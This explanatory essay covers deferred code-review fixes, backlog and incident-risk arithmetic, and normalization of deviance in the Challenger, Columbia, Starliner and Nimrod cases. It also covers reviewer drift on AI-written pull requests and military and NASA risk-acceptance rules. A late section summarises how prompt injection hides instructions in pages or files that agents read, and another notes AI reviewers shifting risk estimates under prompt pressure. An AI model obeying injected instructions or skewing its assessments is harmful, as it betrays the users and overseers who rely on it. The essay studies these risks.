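Most of the effect may come from long files. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one, and when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for file size, the link between CodeHealth and cost nearly disappeared. They argue that long files are part of what makes code unhealthy, so the adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. That seems reasonable, but it means a team should expect savings from splitting up huge files and perhaps none from changes that only improve the score. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which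 sells the metric, but they publicly registered their hypothesis and analysis before any pull request had finished the process, which limits their ability to choose a flattering result afterwards.

All of this measures the kind of debt Cunningham had in mind. It doesn't measure the consequences of the missing rate limit. The file that lacks it might be short and tidy, need only a few more lines to fix, and take an AI reviewer no extra effort to read.

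### Forty deferrals a week

A single deferred fix may be harmless, but reviewers who defer one fix usually defer many. Suppose that the shop has grown, that its reviewers now defer 40 fixes a week, and that developers close each one after ten weeks on average. The number open at any time settles at

40 per week × 10 weeks = 400

This relation, known as Little's law, holds for any steady queue. It uses the mean time to close, which can be much longer than the time a typical ticket takes. If a team defers 40 fixes a week and they take the mean of 872 hours from the issue-tracker study to close, about 208 will be open at any time. Using the study's median of 25 hours instead would give an estimate of only about six.

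Now suppose that developers never close a quarter of the fixes. That rate is well below the one that makes a conditional pass no longer worthwhile in the payment example, but it leaves another ten fixes open every week, or 520 a year. The other three quarters still take ten weeks each and account for 300 open items at any time. The backlog is therefore about 820 after a year and about 1,340 after two. A report on average closing time wouldn't reveal this growth, because it would cover only closed tickets and so would still show ten weeks.

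Suppose a backlog has 400 open items, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them causes an incident that year is 0.999^400, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one.

| Backlog over the year | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 400 | 33% |
| 820 | 56% |
| 1,340 | 74% |

So a reviewer can correctly judge that each deferral is 99.9% likely to do no harm this year, and the shop can still face a one-in-three chance of an incident. Somebody has to add up the deferrals to find that figure, because no individual review shows it.

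Real faults are rarely independent. If 50 endpoints lack a rate limit for the same reason, an attacker who finds one will probably try the rest, so incidents come in clusters. For the same average risk per item, clustering makes a year without incidents more likely and a bad year much worse. Faults that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For example, an attacker can combine a page that reveals customers' email addresses with a login form that allows unlimited password guesses.

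The items also don't all carry the same risk. Suppose that ten of the 400 each have a 2% chance of causing an incident and the other 390 each have a 0.05% chance. The overall chance is still 33%, but fixing those ten brings it down to 18%. Fixing the oldest or easiest items first would be a poor way to achieve that reduction.

The backlog stays steady only if developers complete deferred fixes as fast as reviewers defer new ones. If AI-written changes raise the number of deferrals to 60 a week and developers still complete 40, the backlog grows by more than 1,000 a year. In the public repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, the number of surviving problems from AI commits rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. A backlog can grow even if developers fix the same share of problems as before, because AI assistants add more code each month.

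### When waiting is the better choice

Deferring a fix can still be reasonable. Developers eventually deleted the code behind 44% of the removed comments that Zampetti and colleagues examined, so any earlier fix to that code would have been useful only until then. Suppose the confusing error message from the earlier example would take four hours to fix today and five hours next month, when the developer has to relearn the code. If there is a 40% chance that the shop retires the page before then, waiting reduces the expected work to three hours. That saves an hour on average, so waiting is worthwhile if the message does less than an hour's worth of harm in the meantime. Waiting is not worthwhile for the missing rate limit, because one night of card testing would cost far more than the developer's saved time is worth.

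*Wait For It* is about "on-hold" debt, where a developer can't make a repair until something else happens, such as a fix in a library that the program depends on. Blocking the developer's change wouldn't make the library fix arrive any sooner. A program can check whether the new version of the library is out and remind the developer to make the repair, whereas a comment that says only "improve this" doesn't specify any event that should prompt someone to return to it.

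Holding back a change until its faults are fixed can also be more dangerous than merging it. Suppose the payment endpoint is already live without a rate limit, and a developer submits a change that adds one. The AI reviewer finds a real fault: the limit counts requests separately on each of the shop's four servers, so a thief could send four times as many as intended. But if the reviewer fails the change, the endpoint stays open to unlimited requests until the developer has built a shared counter. The shop is safer if it merges the imperfect limit that evening and sets a date for the counter.

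## How do repeated exceptions become the accepted standard?

Suppose the shop merges the rate limit that counts requests separately on each server. The deadline for building the shared counter passes without any fraud, and the team moves it. A month later a developer submits a second endpoint with the same kind of limit, and the reviewer approves it because the first one has caused no trouble. Nobody decides to lower the standard, but by the tenth endpoint nobody mentions a shared counter, and a new engineer who asks about one is told that the shop doesn't do it that way.

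A group can come to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after years of trouble with the seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

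In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers went through much the same steps after one flight after another:

1. A flight comes back with damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers analyse the damage and conclude that the part still has a margin of safety.
3. Managers formally accept the risk and launch again.
4. The flight ends safely, which seems to confirm the analysis.
5. The limit of acceptable damage widens to include what happened, so only something worse will count as a new problem.

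Each decision starts from the limit the previous one set, and nobody compares it with the original design, so a series of small steps can end in a condition that everyone would have refused at the start.

### The O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at every joint to keep hot gas in. The primary ring was meant to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), so by that standard any burn mark on them was a failure.

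| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had lost 53 thousandths of an inch | NASA didn't enter the damage in its problem-tracking system |
| February 1984 | Hot gas had eroded two primary rings | NASA accepted some erosion, because analysis put the worst case at 90 thousandths and a ring had sealed in a test with 95 missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
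| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | NASA put a constraint on later launches, then waived it every time |

In December 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, conceded that the secondary ring, the backup, might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 officials signed a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed despite an unmet requirement. Yet in February 1985 Thiokol was still justifying damage to the primary ring partly by saying the secondary ring would hold.

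A launch constraint should stop flights until engineers have solved a problem or shown that it will not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed one for the booster seals in July 1985, then waived it for each of the next seven flights. Five of the first six came back with heat damage or traces of hot gas at the seals, and the seventh was Challenger's last flight.

Mulloy told the commission that the constraint meant checking, before each launch, whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", so past damage had become the standard for judging new damage. A commissioner told him that as NASA saw more erosion, "your criteria for, say, flight went up too", and Mulloy agreed that this had happened even after a primary ring failed to seal.

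In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its own engineers were still looking for a repair. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so the constraint did not come up as an open item in the final review. Mulloy later called the closure an error. Developers do something similar when they delete a TODO comment without changing the code below it.

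### Following the rules

Vaughan's normalization of deviance can fairly be described as relaxing standards, but the often-repeated description of it as rule-breaking is a misreading. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, includes both ideas when he explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing" standards.

Vaughan began by suspecting misconduct. Misconduct required rule violations, so Vaughan examined the ones that the commission had identified, according to a quotation in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan concluded that people at NASA had mostly followed its procedures. The rules allowed managers to waive a requirement if they wrote down a rationale, and the managers wrote one. Mulloy was entitled to waive the constraint and did so in the proper reviews.

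The commission did find some breaches. Marshall should have reported the launch constraint to more senior managers, who apparently never learned of it. But reporting it might not have changed much, because NASA headquarters heard a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

An audit that looks only for broken rules would miss this kind of drift, in software as well as in spaceflight. For example, soloscrum lets a reviewer skip a finding that conflicts with a project convention. Once ten endpoints count requests separately on each server, an AI reviewer could reasonably take that for the convention and skip the finding on the eleventh, and it would still be following its instructions. The percentile thresholds in Meta's RADAR can drift similarly.

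### A due date after the launch

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The design requirements prohibited such debris, but foam came off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers increasingly saw the foam loss as a maintenance matter with each safe landing. NASA used the category "in-family" for problems that engineers had seen before and believed they understood.

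On 7 October 2002, during shuttle flight STS-112, a chunk of foam about a foot long broke off the fuel tank, near the struts that join it to the shuttle, and hit one of the boosters. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. NASA had given that classification to every earlier foam loss it had noticed from this spot. This time managers instead assigned the fuel-tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction.

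| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2002 | Foam breaks off during STS-112 |
| 10 November 2002 | Planned launch of the next flight, STS-113 |
| 5 December 2002 | Original due date for the explanation and proposed correction |
| 16 January 2003 | Columbia launches, and foam strikes its wing |
| After Columbia's planned return | Revised due date |

This was a conditional pass. The shuttle could keep flying provided that engineers explained the foam, but the explanation was due after the landing. Foam endangers a shuttle during launch, so the explanation could not prevent any of the harm on that flight. In the payment example's terms, k was 1 for both STS-113 and Columbia, much as it would be for stolen card numbers.

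The lower classification also meant that NASA didn't have to discuss the STS-112 foam at the readiness review for Columbia's flight. Its rules required the review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions, and the documents from that review don't discuss the foam at all.

The higher classification had not been much of a safeguard either. After the first known loss from this spot, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles. The paperwork didn't mention any correction to the foam.

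### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing's Starliner is a more recent case that fits Vaughan's sequence only in part. In June 2024 the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA later brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in another spacecraft. In February 2026 NASA released the investigators' report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

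The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the main findings. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first had suggested that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond the range engineers had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the investigations after the uncrewed flights often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained.

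Starliner flew again with a known fault that had been formally accepted but not fully explained. But it had flown only twice before, so a limit had little opportunity to widen step by step. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off contract, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a NASA culture of wanting two companies able to carry crews. Starliner is good evidence that NASA still sometimes flew with problems it had not explained, and weaker evidence for the whole of Vaughan's process.

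### What 24 safe flights can prove

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight independently has a probability p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

At 95% confidence, then, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Dividing 3 by the number of safe trials gives a quick approximation of this limit, and is how we got the earlier figure of 3% for 100 faultless code changes. To show that the risk was below 1%, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row.

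The 12% is an upper limit, not an estimate. A run of 24 safe flights is about ten times as likely at a 1% risk as at a 10% risk, so the managers were right to find the run somewhat reassuring. But the calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. When a team widens its limits after each success, the earlier trials took place under easier conditions than the next one. Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

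The damage to the rings was more informative than the safe landings. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the comparison showed damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. Thiokol had a reason to look for this pattern beforehand, so it deserves less suspicion than most patterns found after an accident. In the company's laboratory tests in early 1985, the rubber stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

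Columbia's managers cited a longer safety record but counted the wrong flights. A slide at the readiness review for STS-113 noted that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from the area near the struts. Only those three flights are relevant to whether a large piece from that area could destroy a shuttle, and three safe outcomes can't rule out a 63% chance of disaster each time. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area on the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted only the flights with usable photographs, found two losses that NASA had missed, and concluded that foam came off there on about 10% of flights.

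Meta's combined incident rate for RADAR could hide a riskier group of changes in the same way, despite resting on far more data.

### Schedule pressure and hindsight

A simpler explanation for these decisions is that managers were in a hurry. Two NASA officials told the commission that the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next shuttle could fly, although L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this. In 2002 NASA was trying to deliver Node 2, a part of the space station, on time, and the Columbia board thought this appeared to have influenced the decision to keep flying. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators on the stress of "persistent proximity to launch". For 41 months of a five-year period, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date.

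Vaughan did not deny the pressure but argued that it had become part of how people at NASA ordinarily judged risk, so they didn't feel they were trading safety for the schedule. Schedule pressure and normalization are hard to separate as explanations because they predict many of the same decisions, but the history of the foam helps a little. NASA had closed anomalies without curing the foam loss in 1983, 1990 and 1992, long before the Node 2 deadline. The lower classification, with its late due date, was new in October 2002. Schedule pressure probably explains why managers dropped that last safeguard when they did, and normalization explains why it seemed safe to drop.

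Hindsight is a more serious objection. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that the commission considered the Challenger accident predictable, but the commission already knew which part had failed and could search the files for warnings about it. In 1983 the boosters did not stand out, and Weeks remembered them as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Vaughan's steps also describe a lot of sensible engineering that rarely gets written about, in which tests show that a part can tolerate more than its designers assumed, the engineers raise the limit, and nothing bad happens.

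One reply is that some of the warnings came before the Challenger accident. Marshall engineers called the joint design unacceptable in the late 1970s, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote that its failure could mean "loss of human life". However, any large project produces warnings, and many turn out to be wrong.

A better test is whether exceeding a limit ever stops the work, because this doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. NASA's analysis had put the worst possible erosion at 90 thousandths of an inch, and then a ring lost 171. Mulloy's explanation was that the 90 applied only to rings that sealed, and that a low-pressure leak check before the flight had failed to reveal that this one could not. NASA raised the pressure of the check and kept flying. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, pointed out that the result should also have cast doubt on the analysis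 of the other joints. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

### No attacks so far

The essay Willison was recommending, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Security researcher Johann Rehberger published it on his blog, Embrace The Red, in December 2025. He uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents that can act on it. Companies know that their models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. They deploy the agents anyway, often without human oversight or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage). According to a summary on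 daily.dev, a news site for programmers, people mistake the absence of successful attacks for robust security.

The arithmetic supports Rehberger. Suppose the shop's agent has carried out 10,000 actions without an incident. The risk per action could still be as high as 0.03%. If the shop then lets the agent take 100,000 actions a week, it could have 30 incidents a week.

Even this calculation is too optimistic when there are attackers. Every launch exposed the O-rings to hot gas, so each safe flight was a real test of the seals. But an agent that nobody has tried to attack has not been tested against attacks, and a first year without an incident may only mean that criminals chose other targets. Once an attack works, criminals can repeat it against every company that uses the same agent.

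Rehberger's use of the term is looser than Vaughan's, though. NASA had a written standard and moved away from it, whereas many companies never had a standard for AI agents. The comparison fits best where one existed, as when a team at first requires a person to approve every command and then drops the requirement because nothing has gone wrong. (Fatigue from approving so many commands can lead to the same result.)

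### Do reviewers relax over time?

Code review leaves a record of each decision, so researchers can check whether reviewers' standards drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The increase was larger between the first and last tenths.

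| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The drift was not universal. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, and 28% became less so.

These reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would have the same effect, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

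Two of the study's checks help narrow the possible explanations. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. A third check found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, but this is less convincing because each reviewer's experience grows over time and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same result from the same collection of pull requests, so it is not independent confirmation. Its search for drift in the wording of comments found only a weak signal, partly because half of the comments had 11 words or fewer.

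Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked how willing reviewers were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated AI-written changes lower than human-written ones, and 21 rated them higher. This doesn't contradict the drift, because a group can relax only if it starts out strict, and in January 2025 the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved agents' changes less often than people's. The surveys also record only what people say they do, at one moment.

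The decline in comments may have more to do with workload than with AI authorship. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with June 2026. Human comments per line of code fell to 36% of their starting level for changes with signs of AI use, but also to 46% for other changes. Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. This rough comparison suggests that reviewers were spreading similar effort over far more code.

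### Twice the load, no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review inside one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and they did so in ten months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

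The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests, so their number grew with the total.

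Reverts declined slightly as a share of the company's pull requests, whereas they should have risen if that thinner review had let many more serious faults through. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 14 days of merging AI-written code.

Reviewers seem to have given less attention to code in general, rather than to AI code in particular. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the rest and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The comparison of comments per line also suggests a general decline in attention. The company may have lost little from this decline if many of the missing comments concerned style or if the AI reviewers caught the same bugs.

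The stable revert rate is based on a very large number of changes, which makes it stronger evidence in that respect than NASA's 24 safe flights. However, He and colleagues warn that counting reverts and quick follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. For example, thieves might find the shop's payment endpoint three months after the merge. The developer would then probably add a rate limit instead of reverting the whole endpoint, and neither measure would capture the fraud.

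## Who may accept a risk in safety engineering?

If the shop's payment endpoint goes live without a rate limit and fraud follows, the head of payments will have to answer for the loss, rather than the developer who wrote the endpoint or the engineer who approved it. The head of payments may not hear about the missing limit until then. Engineers who build weapons, spacecraft and government computer systems work under written rules meant to prevent this. The rules differ in detail, but two principles recur: a larger risk needs a more senior person to accept it, and the person who accepts a risk should not be the person who assessed it.

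The cost calculation for the payment endpoint helps explain both. A security engineer is well placed to estimate the probability of a fault. The head of payments knows more about the costs, such as how much fraud the shop can absorb, and can pay for a repair or postpone the launch. Separating the two jobs also protects the estimate. The AI reviewers that Kudum and colleagues tested shifted their probabilities when the prompt changed the costs, and a manager who has promised a launch date has a motive to do the same.

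### The American military's matrix

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how the US military and its contractors rate hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, or "mishap" in the standard's terms. Engineers first decide how bad the mishap could be.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
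| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Any one of these harms, or environmental damage, is enough to put a hazard in a category. The engineers then judge how likely the mishap is. A "frequent" mishap will probably happen often in the life of a single item, such as one truck, and a "probable" one will happen several times. An "occasional" mishap will probably happen at some point, a "remote" one is unlikely but possible, and an "improbable" one generally has odds below one in a million. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level.

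| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), names the people who may accept each level.

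| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The head of acquisition for a military service, or for the whole department | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The program manager, who runs this one | No |

The users' representative speaks for the people who will operate the equipment or be near it. The representative comes from a command or agency at the same level as the person accepting the risk, so neither can settle the matter by outranking the other.

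A risk must be accepted before the military exposes anyone to the hazard. The US Department of Defense adopted this requirement in March 2007, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association. The requirement rules out the arrangement NASA used before Columbia's last flight, in which the explanation for the foam loss was due after the landing.

The standard has changed little since 2012. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version, Change 1, which a standards catalogue lists as the most current. According to slides by DeLuca, a working group was considering a successor in 2024 and had identified 62 gaps in the text. Job titles are changing faster, and AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) reports that the Air Force renamed its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition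 executives" from 4 July 2026.

### A battery that can catch fire

Suppose the US Army is buying an electric truck whose battery can overheat while charging. Soldiers sleep in the building where the trucks charge, so a fire could kill someone, and the hazard is rated catastrophic. Tests suggest that a typical truck will probably have such a fire at some point in its life, so the probability is rated occasional. Together, these ratings make the risk high. The Army's head of acquisition would have to accept it, with the formal agreement of the soldiers' representative, before anyone sleeps in that building.

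The program manager would presumably rather fix the truck. MIL-STD-882E ranks the possible remedies, starting with a design that removes the hazard and ending with signs, training and protective equipment. In this case they might lead to the following ratings:

- **A design change that makes overheating rare:** a fire becomes unlikely but possible. The risk drops to serious, and a program executive officer may accept it.
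- **A better battery and an automatic cut-off:** the odds fall below one in a million. The risk drops to medium, and the program manager may accept it alone.
- **A battery that cannot burn:** the engineers record the hazard as eliminated, and nobody has to accept anything.

A sign telling soldiers not to sleep near the trucks would be the least preferred fix. The standard advises against relying only on signs and procedures for a hazard that could kill, and a hazard can't be rated "eliminated" because of training or warnings, however extensive.

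Each step down the matrix also changes who has to sign. If the engineers rate the fire as improbable instead of remote, the program manager can accept the risk without a superior's signature or the soldiers' agreement. The lead engineer responsible for the analysis works for the program manager, and may feel pressure to choose the lower rating. Measured frequencies, which the standard recommends over verbal labels, leave less room for wishful rating, but they may not exist for a new truck. Even without pressure, experts can give the same hazard different labels, as the CVSS raters did with software vulnerabilities.

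"Remote" can also sound more reassuring than it should. The standard defines each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. A "remote" mishap is unlikely for any one truck, but the Army can reasonably expect it to happen somewhere in the fleet. If each of 4,000 trucks has a one-in-2,000 chance of a fire over its life, the official who accepts this risk should expect about two fires.

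### What an authorizing official cannot delegate

US federal agencies handle computer security differently. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2) gives the decision on each system to an authorizing official, a senior manager who formally takes responsibility for running the system. The framework is voluntary for private companies.

The official may appoint a representative to coordinate the process, question the engineers and analyse the risk. The official can delegate everything except making and signing the authorization decision, which is how the official accepts the risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* states that the purpose of this step is accountability.

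Suppose the missing rate limit is in a federal agency's new payment system. A control assessor, who tests the system's safeguards, reports the missing limit, rates its severity and may recommend a repair. The system's owner adds a plan for building the limit. The representative reviews both documents and asks what the official would want to know. The official then decides whether the public may use the system before the limit exists. If so, the missing limit stays in the assessment report, and the agency must keep watching for anything that increases the risk. If developers build the limit later, the assessor tests it and updates the report but keeps the original result. NASA's staff had marked the Challenger seal problem as closed without a repair, and a lasting record of the original result makes such a closure harder to hide.

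The framework relies on choosing an official senior enough for the system, rather than on a matrix that sends a risk up one rank at a time. Such officials typically control the system's budget or answer for the work it supports, so they can pay for a repair. But NIST warns in a footnote that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and may not understand the risks they create for the whole organisation. Agencies are therefore meant to have a "risk executive", a person or group that looks at the combined risk from all their systems, and the official consults the risk executive before deciding.

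### Independent engineers at NASA

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in force until April 2027, holds one named individual, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. For a project's own risks, this is usually the project manager. A Technical Authority, a specialist who oversees projects independently, must also sign, stating whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager is entitled to accept a risk of this size, and whether the risk is acceptable.

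NASA has three kinds of Technical Authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* traces the system to a recommendation by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

A Technical Authority who disagrees must escalate the decision to the next level of management. If the Technical Authority agrees, the manager still has to report the accepted risk one level up so that someone there can track the total, which nobody did at the shop with 400 deferred fixes.

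Under the rules, managers also accept risk when they relax a safety requirement, grant a waiver, cancel a promised test or go ahead at a readiness review despite a known problem, even if nobody describes the decision that way. Each decision needs a documented justification and the same signatures. On paper, managers today could not avoid this requirement by calling the foam loss an "action" instead of an anomaly.

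People in danger also have a say, though mostly through others. Their official spokesperson and their managers must formally consent on their behalf, and NASA's Administrator consents for the general public. An earlier NASA directive, since cancelled, also required the consent of the person taking the risk. NASA explained there that a supervisor had to agree as well because the risk taker might be reluctant to say no. NASA's current safety policy (NASA, 2022) lets employees refuse work if they consider its risk of death or serious injury to them unacceptable. An astronaut who has trained for years for one flight may find that right hard to use.

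These rules had been in force for two years when Starliner carried its first crew. They make it easier to tell who accepted a risk, but they did not stop NASA from accepting thruster problems it poorly understood.

### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had led the official review, which reported in October 2009.

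The Nimrod had a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence project team that managed the Nimrod, and the research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, and held all three organisations partly responsible despite their formally separate roles.

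Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's main criticisms. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe (H73) was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly. The review concluded that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

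The project team could have found out by reading the documents. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, recounts the review's finding that the wing commander who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully.

An unclassified hazard cannot be placed on a risk matrix, so no rule can determine how senior the person accepting it must be. Whoever signs the whole document accepts the hazard without knowing how serious it is. Rating a hazard is also not enough if the rating is wrong. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", which was plainly wrong according to the review.

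### Named commanders

After the review, the Ministry of Defence created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. It also made individual commanders, known as duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. They form a chain with three levels:

- **Delivery duty holder:** usually the commander of an air station or a similar unit, who is responsible for the flying done there.
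- **Operating duty holder:** a more senior officer, responsible for several such units.
- **Senior duty holder:** the head of the service, such as the Chief of the Air Staff.

A duty holder must be satisfied that a risk is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would take effort or money grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who isn't satisfied on both counts must escalate the risk to the next level or stop the flying that causes it.

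The Nimrod's safety case had gone to a team that managed the aircraft and its contracts. Under the new system, engineers still assess the aircraft, but a commander of the people who fly it has to accept the risk. The commander is also named in advance, so after an accident nobody has to work out which of several organisations made the decision.

### An alert that didn't work

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If their readings differ, at least one is wrong, and an alert is supposed to tell the pilots. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert. But the software tied it to an optional angle-of-attack indicator, so the alert worked only on aircraft with that option, according to a Boeing statement in *Boeing releases statement on 737 MAX disagree alert* (Arabian Aerospace).

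| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Boeing engineers discover that the alert doesn't work on aircraft without the optional indicator |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin that mentions the alert |
| 7 November 2018 | The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues a directive that also mentions it |
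| After the directive | Boeing tells the FAA what its engineers found in 2017 |
| December 2018 | A Boeing safety review board considers the problem again |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing all 157 people aboard |

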